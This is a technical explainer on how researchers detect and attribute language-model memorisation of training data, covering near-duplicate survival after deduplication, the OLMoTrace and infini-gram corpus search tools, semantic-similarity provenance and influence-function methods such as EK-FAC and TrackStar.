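Many of the passages that models still completed after exact copies were removed from the training data came from templates. One web page has questions about the Irish McSweeney family's origin, crest and coat of arms, and the same site has a page about the English Ragsdale family with almost identical wording. Deleting the exact McSweeney passage leaves the pages for other surnames, so a model can learn the template from those and copy the surname from the prompt. Models also still completed a definition of dyslexia that many sites presumably reproduce with small changes.

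Ken Liu's team randomly sampled a few of the removed passages that models still completed, and searched the original training data for passages within 20 edits of each, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one unit of text. They found near-duplicates of every sampled passage.

With stricter filters, the passages that the model still completed included fewer near-duplicates and a larger share of predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. To check this, the team tested these passages on the original GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had trained on different data, and on a new model trained on other parts of FineWeb-Edu. Both completed a larger share of the passages when the filter was stricter, as expected if the passages were patterns that any model can continue. The result from the new model is less informative, because other parts of FineWeb-Edu may also contain near-duplicates.

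The team found no creative reconstruction, meaning a completion that neither similar training text nor a recognisable pattern could explain. This conclusion rests partly on manual inspection, and the search covered only a few of the passages that the models still completed after removal, because it required a lot of computation. The models tested also had at most 2.8 billion parameters. A much larger model can predict more text from general knowledge, so it might complete some passages that these models could not.

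### Learning a text from altered copies

In a second experiment, the team tried to make models complete a text without showing them any long unbroken stretch of it. They chose three short texts published too recently for the models to have trained on, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They made up to 2,000 altered copies of each text and fine-tuned models from the Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 families on these copies.

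Models trained on copies that contained only fragments of a text, surrounded by random tokens, mostly failed to complete the text when the fragments were short. They did much better when the copies had random tokens scattered through the text instead. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the texts after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random, because the random tokens were in different places in different copies. Training on copies with randomly changed upper and lower case also generally enabled models to complete the text. A person can still read such a copy, but its tokens are largely different, so it may share no run of tokens with the original. Larger models usually did better under the same conditions.

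The altered copies contained the text, and making them required the original. The models therefore reproduced a text whose content was in their training data. Ken Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not achieve the same result with natural data.

#### Why no run length works

Both experiments show that no value of n works well when n-gram overlap is used to decide whether a text is in the training data. A large n misses copies with a few changed words, even though a model can learn the original text from them. A small n flags unrelated documents that share common phrases with the text, and it can still miss altered copies.

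The fact that models can complete passages removed from their training data matters when a developer reports on that data. According to Ken Liu's team, OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for benchmark questions by looking for shared runs of 50 characters, and Meta used runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3. Such searches can miss near-duplicates of the questions. The finding also matters when someone asks a developer to remove a text. The usual standard for removal is a model retrained without the text, but such a model may still produce it.

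### How much a near-duplicate counts

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much near-duplicates add to memorisation. They were looking for copyright traps that duplicate filters would miss, so they put 100-token traps into public-domain books and fine-tuned CroissantLLM on the books. The AUC for detecting a trap was 0.59 after one copy and 0.90 after ten exact copies. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens replaced, the AUC was 0.87, and with 32 tokens replaced it was still 0.68.

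In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), the same team turned such results into an exchange rate:

value of a near-duplicate = exact copies that would give the same AUC / number of near-duplicates

If ten near-duplicates make a sequence as detectable as six exact copies would, each near-duplicate is worth 0.6 of an exact copy. Across four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, a near-duplicate with 10% of its tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it was still worth 0.13 to 0.19.

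The models could also connect fragments across interruptions. A copy was worth 0.83 when the team inserted one random token between runs of 20 tokens, but only 0.48 when they scattered the same runs separately through the training data. Replacing words with others that preserved the sense of a sentence led to only slightly more memorisation than replacing them with random words, and paraphrases contributed mostly through the words they shared with the original.

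Near-duplicates are common in real training data. In SlimPajama, a corpus whose developers had already removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-duplicates within 10 edits. If each near-duplicate counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, together they would have as much influence as 1,800 exact copies, so deleting every exact copy would remove less than half of the sequence's influence. This calculation is rough, because the team measured the 0.6 figure with far fewer copies, but it makes the 40% survival rate unsurprising.

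Near-duplicates also complicate counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a text. If the Ragsdale page and others like it stay in the corpus, a model will complete the McSweeney page about equally well whether or not it trained on that page. The page's counterfactual memorisation is then close to zero, although both models have stored the wording. To test whether a model stored a text, a researcher has to remove both the text and its near-duplicates. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) examines the same problem for membership tests on exact records.

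A tester also can't simply use an edited version of a passage as a control. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared sentences with versions in which a near-synonym replaced one of the author's words, such as "rather a week" for Jane Austen's "quite a week". The original had a lower loss in 92% to 100% of pairs, typically by about 0.4 per token. The result was just as strong for sentences that appeared only once in the training data, because the author's word usually fits the sentence better. A tester could easily mistake this effect for memorisation, which the comparison began to measure only above about a thousand copies.

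### Code that works the same way

Computer code makes the problem harder, because two functions can do the same thing with almost no text in common. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) studied functions from the later training data of several models. For each function, they gave a model the opening line and some of the preceding code, then compared the model's version with the original. They ran the same test on a reference model, usually an earlier version that had not yet been trained on that data.

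OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of the Python functions from one collection almost word for word, and the reference model completed 1.2%. Functions count as counterfactually memorised if OLMo-3-32B completed them and the reference model did not, and these made up 0.5%. This is more than the difference of 0.4 percentage points because the reference model also completed a few functions that OLMo-3-32B missed. A test without the reference model would have attributed all 1.6% to training on this collection, about three times the counterfactually memorised share.

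The 1.2% may reflect memorisation as well as predictability, because the collection consists of rewritten code and the reference model may have trained on earlier versions of some functions. The 0.5% therefore measures what the later training added, and the model may have memorised more than that in total.

The team then looked for functional memorisation, in which a model reproduces what a function does but not its text. An AI coding agent wrote ten sets of inputs for each function and ran both the original and the model's version on them. The team counted the two as equivalent if they behaved the same on at least 80% of the inputs. In one case, the trained model wrote a function with a different structure but the same fixed values for particular cities, and its outputs matched the original's on 80% of the inputs. The reference model's outputs never matched.

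Across models and programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions were functionally memorised, meaning that only the trained model produced a match and the match shared little text with the original. For OLMo-3-32B, comparing text missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged.

Functional memorisation was more common when the training data contained many functions with similar meaning. Python functions that the model matched only in behaviour had an average of 83 such similar functions, compared with 14 for functions it did not match. Close textual copies were the better predictor of near-verbatim completion, which agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding that memorised wording depends mainly on shared tokens.

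These rates are less certain than those for text. The model was trained on much more than the functions under test, so it may simply have become better at programming. Meeus and colleagues reduced this risk by selecting functions with distinctive logic, and fixed values for particular cities are hard to guess. But a generic sorting routine that passes the same tests would be weak evidence of memorisation.

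### Is completion evidence of training?

Ken Liu and colleagues conclude that a model completing a text may not be enough evidence that the text was in its training data, as defined by an n-gram rule. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) read this paper and one by John Morris and colleagues as arguing that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They reject that argument and give two main replies.

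One interpretation is that near-duplicates are "functionally members" of the training data. A text counts as a member if the training data contain a sequence of the same length within a chosen number of edits of it. Under this definition, when a model completes a deleted passage after training on a near-duplicate, the completion test correctly identifies the passage as a member, and the n-gram rule wrongly classifies it as a non-member.

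Ken Liu's results mostly support the explanation that models could still complete removed passages because near-duplicates remained in the training data. His team calls many of these passages de facto members, and the completion rate fell from 40% to 1% as the filter removed more near-duplicates. Cooper and colleagues object that the team did not remove near-duplicates from its supposed non-members. This criticism is fair for the exact-deletion test but much less so for the five-token filter, which must have caught most near-duplicates.

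But an edit limit is also arbitrary. If the limit is five edits in 50 tokens, a copy with six counts as a non-member. Models learned the text from copies with half their tokens replaced, which fall far outside any strict limit, and from copies with random capitals, which also fall far outside it if the rule counts tokens.

Whether a near-duplicate should count also depends on the purpose of the test. If a novelist wants to know whether a model stored her sentences, a pirated copy with different punctuation should count the same as the original. The owner of the surname site would want to know whether the developer collected the McSweeney page, and the model's completion of that page shows only that it learned the template, perhaps from another site.

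The second reply concerns predictable text. Cooper and colleagues set the threshold for memorisation with matched controls, so the threshold is higher for kinds of text that are easy to complete. Their results show why this is necessary. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of Wikipedia passages in its training data, but also for nearly 2% of passages from newer pages. When it had to produce 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one of 5,000 newer ones, and that one turned out to contain text from the training data.

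Prompts can also create false evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues tested a method that counts a text as memorised if it can find a shorter prompt that produces it. With a slightly relaxed success rule, they found a 14-token prompt that led Llama 2 13B to a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

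Matched controls limit how often a test wrongly flags new passages on average, but they do not identify which flags are wrong. If a test wrongly flags one new passage in a thousand, that passage may well be a list of Roman numerals, for which ordinary Wikipedia articles are poor controls. A tester still has to check whether a flagged passage follows a pattern or a template. Ken Liu's team also tested completions of only 25 tokens, between the two lengths Cooper and colleagues measured, and did not estimate how often their models would complete matched new text of that length.

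Cooper and colleagues are right that if a model completes 50 tokens of unusual prose without help from the prompt, it almost certainly trained on that wording in some form. Ken Liu's experiments with natural data contain no counterexample. But as Ken Liu and colleagues point out, the source may be an altered copy that an n-gram rule misses, so a developer cannot rebut such a completion just by showing that an n-gram search of the training data found no match.

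## OLMoTrace: searching the whole training corpus for matching text

OLMoTrace, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), searches the training data of Ai2's OLMo models for text that matches a response from them and displays the documents containing it. Ai2 can offer this because it publishes that data. A match in an n-gram search shows that the wording was in the training data. Finding no match is less informative, because the model may still have learned the passage from an altered copy.

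*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. At launch the tool worked with three models, which HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* lists as the instruction-following versions of OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 13B and OLMoE 1B-7B. In November 2025, Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced a model family with "full traceability back to training data". The newsletter Data Phoenix reports that the tool also works with Olmo 3.1, released that December.

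### A sorted index

OLMoTrace uses infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues introduced in *Infini-gram* (2024). Infini-gram relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in a corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This lets OLMoTrace find matching text without reading trillions of tokens for every query.

Take a corpus of one sentence, "the cat sat and the cat ran". Its seven words give seven suffixes:

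| Row | Position of first word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and the cat ran |
| 2 | 6 | cat ran |
| 3 | 2 | cat sat and the cat ran |
| 4 | 7 | ran |
| 5 | 3 | sat and the cat ran |
| 6 | 5 | the cat ran |
| 7 | 1 | the cat sat and the cat ran |

The suffix array is the middle column. Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are next to each other. Those beginning with "the cat" are in rows 6 and 7, so the phrase occurs twice, at positions 5 and 1. To find those rows, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a trillion rows this way takes about 40 steps.

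The real index sorts tokens by their ID numbers and needs 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for its entry in the list. At that rate, an index of 4.6 trillion tokens takes up about 32 terabytes, which OLMoTrace keeps on disk. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counts how often a phrase of any length occurs in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

### From a response to a list of documents

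A response of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible spans, too many to look up one by one. OLMoTrace runs one search per token, for the text from that token to the end of the response. The corpus almost never contains all of this text, but the search finds where it would belong in the sorted list. The entry just before or just after that place must contain the longest opening that the response text shares with any training text.

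Suppose a model trained on the toy corpus writes "and the cat sat down":

| Text searched for | Longest opening in the corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| and the cat sat down | and the cat | Keep |
| the cat sat down | the cat sat | Keep |
| cat sat down | cat sat | Drop, inside "the cat sat" |
| sat down | sat | Drop, inside "the cat sat" |
| down | None | No match |

A span must begin and end with whole words, and it cannot continue past a full stop or a line break. OLMoTrace therefore splits a copied paragraph into sentences, and the longest span it shows may be much shorter than the longest passage the model copied.

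Most of the remaining spans are ordinary phrases. To find the unusual ones, OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data:

span probability = frequency of token 1 × frequency of token 2 × … × frequency of token n

OLMoTrace calculates a probability for each matching span by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the corpus, and keeps the spans with the lowest probabilities. A span of eight common tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. A span of four rare tokens that each make up one millionth of it has a probability of 10⁻²⁴, so the shorter span ranks higher. The tool keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the response, or 23 for a response of 458 tokens.

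OLMoTrace then retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if more than ten match. A standard search formula called BM25 ranks these documents by the words they share with the prompt and response, giving more weight to words that few of the documents contain. In a test on 98 conversations with responses averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

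OLMoTrace also merges overlapping spans into one highlight. In the toy example, it would highlight "and the cat sat", which does not occur as a whole in the corpus. Before relying on a match, a user therefore has to open the document and check how much of the highlighted text it contains.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues had an expert rate the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o rated the same results slightly lower, and the team used it to tune the tool. With the final settings, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five, and 55.1% of the top five documents scored at least 2. The rest were off topic, too broad or too vague. The ratings measure only whether a document is about the right subject, so a document can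 score 3 without having contributed to the response.

### What a match establishes

An exact match proves that the span was in the training data, but not that the model memorised it or that the displayed document influenced the response. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or as evidence that its claims are true.

In one OLMoTrace example, OLMo was solving a competition maths problem and correctly calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 as 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210. The same line occurred in its post-training data. The model may have memorised the line, but a model that had only learned the formula would probably write the same thing, because this is the usual way to set out the calculation.

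Short matches are also common in human-written text. Liu, Min and colleagues tested human-written documents from outside the Pile's training set, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with them. For at least half the tokens in the human-written documents, the six preceding tokens also appeared consecutively in the remaining training data. OLMo 2's corpus is about 13 times as large, so coincidental matches there should be longer.

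This baseline also matters when a rights holder searches a corpus for a whole work. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) measures the share of a book's or song's words that fall within runs of at least N words found in a corpus, with N starting at five. A high share at five words is weak evidence that the corpus contains the work, and the coverage scores for fine-tuned models have the same limitation at that length.

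The programmer Simon Willison asked OLMo 3 for a short biography of himself, and the model wrongly wrote that he had co-founded the company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. Willison (2025) reports in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* that none of the documents OLMoTrace highlighted had anything to do with him. One, about a man called Matt Hall, shared the exact phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" with the biography, but this match did not explain either mistake.

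*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work, calls the matches OLMoTrace finds "influential samples". In its example, a model wrote a Chinese sentence about a woman who reads about technology, psychology and history and takes programming classes in her spare time. OLMoTrace found the same wording in a post-training document. A sentence that specific may well be memorised, but the search did not show whether the model would have written it without that document.

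### Phrases with thousands of sources

A phrase that a model has clearly memorised may have no single source. Many source-code files begin with a licence notice that includes the words "This program is distributed in the hope that it will be useful". Suppose 40,000 training documents contain these words and a model writes them. OLMoTrace would show ten of those documents at random, so each would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of appearing, and a second search would almost certainly show ten different ones. The model probably learned the words from all the copies together, and removing one copy would make almost no difference.

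The problem is smaller for the longest spans, most of which occur no more than ten times in OLMo's data. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) examines how often phrases have a manageable number of sources by searching the Pile for phrases that Pythia wrote with high confidence. The researchers prompted the 6.9-billion-parameter model with extracts from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects, then selected every run of six tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9.

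Only 41% of the 4,701 runs occurred in the Pile. About 20% occurred 1 to 49 times, few enough for a person to check all the sources. Half of the runs on the subject of drugs occurred at least 50 times.

Wuhrmann and colleagues label runs with one to four occurrences "memorization", but a count cannot establish this for such a short phrase. In 21% of the runs, some of the wording came from the prompt. The share of matches was only 41%, so high confidence does not imply copying. The true share may be higher, because Pythia and the search index split text into tokens differently, which can hide an exact copy.

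### What exact search misses

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* also points out that infini-gram's count is a minimum, because a curly quotation mark or a moved line break changes the tokens and can hide a copy. Single sentences from books usually have stable counts, but a search for a 140-word paragraph typically returns zero. An offline index can also return nothing, so a tester should confirm that the search finds a phrase known to be in the corpus before relying on a zero.

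*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the changed names broke the code into short runs that many files shared, and the true source often no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second, was about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method's.

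Exact search cannot find a paraphrase that shares only short phrases with its source. It also cannot match a model's English translation to the original French article. It requires the training data, so researchers cannot use it on most commercial models. They can search the public web instead, but a match there does not prove that the developer collected the page.

### Searching by meaning

Paraphrases are easier to find by comparing vectors, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A program calculates a vector for every passage in the corpus and another for the output, then finds the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define an output's novelty as its distance from the closest passage:

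novelty(y) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(v(y), v(d)) over all training passages d

Here v(y) and v(d) are the vectors of the output and the passage, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The team applied this to the full pre-training corpora of two families of small models, SmolLM and SmolLM2. For each output, they retrieved the 100 closest passages and used a second model to compare them with the output in pieces of 50 to 500 tokens. They then calibrated the similarity scores by dividing them by the median score for human-written text from outside the corpus. If an output scored 0.66 and the human median was 0.60, the calibrated score would be 1.1.

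When SmolLM continued a human-written document, its calibrated score was about 1, meaning its text was about as close to the training data as new human writing. Without a document to continue, the models wrote text closer to the training data, especially in short pieces. Davydov and colleagues conclude that the models draw on training data over much longer passages than word matching had suggested. But similarity alone does not establish that the models drew on similar passages in the corpus, since human text that was never in the corpus also closely resembled passages in it.

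Another approach uses vectors from the model that wrote the output. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built this into Steerling-8B, a model that also links its outputs to human-readable concepts. A user can select part of an output and retrieve training passages that the model represents similarly. These passages may reveal more about how the model groups texts than a general search would.

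Madsen and colleagues describe the model as tracing its outputs to training data, but similarity is at best a proxy for influence. A model can calculate a vector for text it never trained on, and that text could be closer to the output than any real source. Two articles that report the same event may have nearly identical vectors even if the model learned the facts from only one of them.

Different methods can select different documents, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

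### How much ordinary output is copied

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how often models reproduce existing text when users make ordinary requests, such as for a tutorial or a short story. They gave 3,696 prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and searched for the output in 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They then calculated the share of output characters that fell within exact matches of at least 50 characters, after discounting text from the prompt.

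The average was between 7% and 15%, depending on the model. It was over 27% for encyclopedia entries, and at least three times as high for explanatory writing as for creative writing. Only about 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained a match of 1,000. The longest matches included 1,170 characters from a Wikipedia article on black holes.

A 50-character match is only about nine words, so these percentages are not rates of memorisation. Some matches were distinctive, but others were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Aerni and colleagues therefore ran the same search on new human writing. Most of it contained no 50-character matches, while the median overlap for some models was as high as 7.5%. Human film reviews averaged over 7%, mainly because some reviewers had copied others. Of the 135 reviews with at least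 80% overlap, 122 were copies of older reviews.

The team also asked the models for news articles about events from before and after their training. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. This suggests that memorisation contributes, although web text from March 2022 or earlier would also match articles about earlier events more often by coincidence.

Ordinary prompts produce almost no copying when a match must be at least 50 tokens long, the usual research threshold. *Mimir* (2026), which is unrelated to the MIMIR benchmark, reports an audit of a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The auditors compared the model's answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English with 141 million training documents and found only two matches of that length. When they used 2,000 prompts taken from the start of training documents, 847 documents had matches of at least 50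 tokens, many of them code, formulas or sequences of numbers.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) makes the same comparison with a score that is 0.5 when a model reproduces as much text in an ordinary setting as when given the opening of a training document. For near-verbatim copying, prompts written as natural sentences gave scores between 0.017 and 0.201. With no prompt, OLMo 3 scored 0.744, so tests that use only the openings of randomly chosen documents can underestimate how much a model reproduces in other settings.

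The measured reduction in copying also depends on the length of the matches counted. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) introduced the Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text can be pieced together from existing web text. *ParaPO* (2025) used this index to test a training method that discourages copying. In creative writing by one version of the Tulu 3 model, the method reduced overlap in runs of 11 from 16.8% to 12.3% but hardly changed overlap in runs of 5. Most of the shorter runs were probably ordinary language that a model cannot avoid.

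*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) looked for rarer phrases in self-published bestsellers on Amazon. It counted phrases of at least five words that appeared in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's web text. According to Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026), these phrases covered 41.6% of the text in the 200 highest-earning books in which a detector found substantial AI-written text. They covered 37.2% in the 200 highest-earning books in which it found none, and 19.1% in a comparison group of prize-winning or nominated literature.

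The 4.4-percentage-point gap between the bestsellers with and without detected AI text may partly reflect phrases that models memorised from books. But the gap between the bestsellers without detected AI text and the literary books was 18.1 points, so the kind of book made a much larger difference than detected AI use. The search also did not identify which book, if any, a model had learned a phrase from.

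## Influence scores on large models: EK-FAC and TrackStar

A corpus search finds documents that match an output, but the model may have learned the wording from other documents. Influence functions try to identify the cause by estimating, for each training document, how much less probable the output would be if the model had been trained without it.

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers estimate each document's effect from the gradients of the finished model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation called EK-FAC. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used another approximation, TrackStar, to search an entire training corpus.

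### Removing one number from an average

The formula is easiest to follow for a model with a single parameter. Suppose the model estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a number x is half the squared distance between x and the estimate θ:

loss(x) = ½(θ − x)²

The average loss is lowest when θ is 4. The three numbers other than 10 have a mean of 2, so removing 10 shifts the estimate by −2.

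An influence function predicts this shift without refitting the model. It uses the gradient of the loss on the 10, which is θ − x = 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature of the average loss, which is how fast its slope changes as θ moves. The curvature in this example is 1 everywhere.

At the minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero. Giving the 10 a little extra weight ε adds a slope of −6ε, and the estimate then has to move until the curvature cancels that slope:

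shift = −ε × gradient / curvature

Removing one of four numbers corresponds to a weight of −1/4, so the predicted shift is −1.5. The formula underestimates the size of the true shift, −2, because it treats the curvature as fixed. Removing a quarter of the data also removes a quarter of the curvature, and −1.5 / 0.75 is −2. If one of 1,000 numbers were removed instead, the error would be about 0.1%.

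In a language model, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, H, with one entry for every pair of parameters. The tester also wants to know how the output changes, not how the parameters do. The full formula therefore includes the gradient of the loss on the output, which researchers call the query:

influence(document, query) = ∇L(query)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(document)

The document's gradient gives the direction in which training on it pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that direction into a parameter change, which is large where the loss curves gently and small where it curves sharply. The query's gradient then converts the parameter change into a change in the output's log probability. A positive score means that another copy of the document would make the output more probable. Grosse and colleagues scale their scores so that 1 means a rise of 1 in the log probability, which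 multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

Curvature can change a score a lot. Suppose a model has two parameters, the document's gradient is (2, 2) and the query's gradient is (1, 1). If we ignore curvature, the score is 2 + 2 = 4. If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, we divide each term by its curvature and the score becomes 0.2 + 20 = 20.2, almost all of it from the second parameter.

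### Where the derivation fails for neural networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that this minimum is the only one, and that the curvature is positive in every direction. These assumptions hold for the four numbers, but not for a large language model. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many parameter settings fit the data equally well. The curvature is zero in some directions, so the formula divides by zero. It can be negative in others, which reverses the sign of the predicted movement.

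The usual fix replaces the Hessian H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, a related matrix whose curvature is never negative. It also adds a small positive number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so H⁻¹ becomes (G + λI)⁻¹. In the example with four numbers, G is also 1, and a damping of 0.1 would change the predicted shift from −1.5 to −1.36.

The fix makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. The new formula estimates how the finished model's parameters would respond to a small change in the document's weight, with a penalty for altering the model's other predictions or moving its parameters far. Researchers call this the proximal Bregman response function. This response can differ from the result of retraining without the document, because retraining might lead the model to a different solution.

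Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against this response function and acknowledge that they did not examine how well it describes actual training. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make the related point that an estimate of the effect of changing a document's weight does not justify a conclusion about removing the document.

### Three approximations and their costs

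Even the repaired formula takes far too much computation to calculate exactly. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curvature matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

#### TracIn

TracIn multiplies the document's gradient by the query's gradient, parameter by parameter, and adds up the results to give a dot product, without using curvature. It does this for several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and combines the scores. This requires computing one gradient per document at each checkpoint.

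A plain dot product favours documents with large gradients, whether or not they are relevant. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0):

| Document | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short relevant note | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.97 |
| Long unrelated page | (3, 40) | 3 | 0.07 |

The dot product ranks the unrelated page first, but the cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, ranks the relevant note first. Grosse and colleagues saw a similar problem in an 810-million-parameter model. The top documents by dot product had no noticeable connection with the query, whereas those chosen by EK-FAC clearly shared words with it.

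#### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stores the curvature of each layer separately, in compressed form. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces this matrix with two matrices of a million entries each, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It also stores a million numbers that correct the curvature along the main directions of these matrices, for a total of three million.

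Researchers have to fit these matrices only once per model. Accounting for the curvature then takes only some matrix multiplications per query. An older method, LiSSA, often takes thousands of steps per query, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC and LiSSA matched the response function about equally well.

For simplicity, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its parameters. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that, for a model with about 1.6 million parameters, EK-FAC's accuracy score was 0.523 with the feed-forward layers alone and 0.612 with the attention layers included.

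Calculating the documents' gradients takes more compute than any other step. Doing this for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as training the model, and a simple search would repeat the work for every query. Grosse and colleagues used two shortcuts. One was to filter the corpus by keywords and score only the 10,000 best matching sequences. The other was to compress the gradients of many queries so that they fit in memory together, which let the team calculate each document's gradient once and use it for all of them. Even so, the team could scan only part of the corpus. For most experiments, they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, so they will have missed any influential document outside that sample.

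#### TrackStar

TrackStar reduces each document to a short list of numbers that can be stored and reused:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the document, for all parameters except those that represent individual tokens.
2. Divide each slope by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already estimated.
3. Multiply the result by random numbers in a way that compresses it from billions of values to 65,536 while roughly preserving dot products.
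4. Apply a further curvature correction, which also reduces whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template.
5. Scale the list to a length of 1.

The query goes through the same steps, and the score is the dot product of the two lists. The second and fourth steps serve the same purpose as the inverse Hessian, and the last step stops long documents from dominating. Because of this last scaling, the TrackStar score measures how closely two gradients align and no longer estimates how much less probable the output would be without the document.

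TrackStar needs one gradient for each document in the corpus, and can then answer any number of queries. Chang and colleagues' index of 365 million documents took up 87 terabytes. That is nearly three times the size of OLMoTrace's index, though the corpus has only about a thirtieth as many tokens.

### Famous quotations in the 2023 experiments

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. To check whether influence scores can detect memorisation, they chose six famous passages and quotations that the models' chat assistant could complete. For each, they scored unfiltered training data for its influence on the completion.

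The top-ranked sequences always contained the exact passage. For the opening of the Gettysburg Address and the first line of *Anna Karenina*, all top 100 sequences contained nearly identical text, and the pattern was the same in all four models.

The top sequence for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, so training on another copy of it would make the completion about 57% more probable. The top sequence for "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way" scored only 0.009, a rise of less than 1%. This score is probably low because the model already gave the line's ending a high probability. If that probability was 0.99, further training could raise the log probability by at most about 0.01.

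Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, explain why this is a general problem for memorised text. The usual loss multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.2 keeps 80% of its weight, while one with a probability of 0.99 keeps 1%. When a model has memorised a passage, nearly all the tokens have probabilities close to 1, both in the output and in the source document, so the influence score depends mainly on the few tokens with the lowest probabilities.

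The top sequence for the Tolstoy quotation from *Anna Karenina* was a review of a different novel, *The Dinner*, in which the reviewer quoted the line. Influence scores rank documents containing the words, so a document that quotes a work can rank above the work itself.

The six passages were also easy cases. Famous quotations appear many times in any large corpus, and a keyword search would have found them too. Grosse and colleagues did not compare their results with such a search or retrain the model without the top documents. The experiment shows that exact copies get high scores, but it doesn't show that the method can find the source of a passage that occurs in only one or two documents.

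#### Ordinary outputs

For ordinary outputs, no single document dominated. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no document scored above 1 for any of the eight queries whose scores the team plotted. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Apart from famous passages, the team found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence. But they searched only part of the corpus, and the model that wrote the responses was larger than the ones they analysed.

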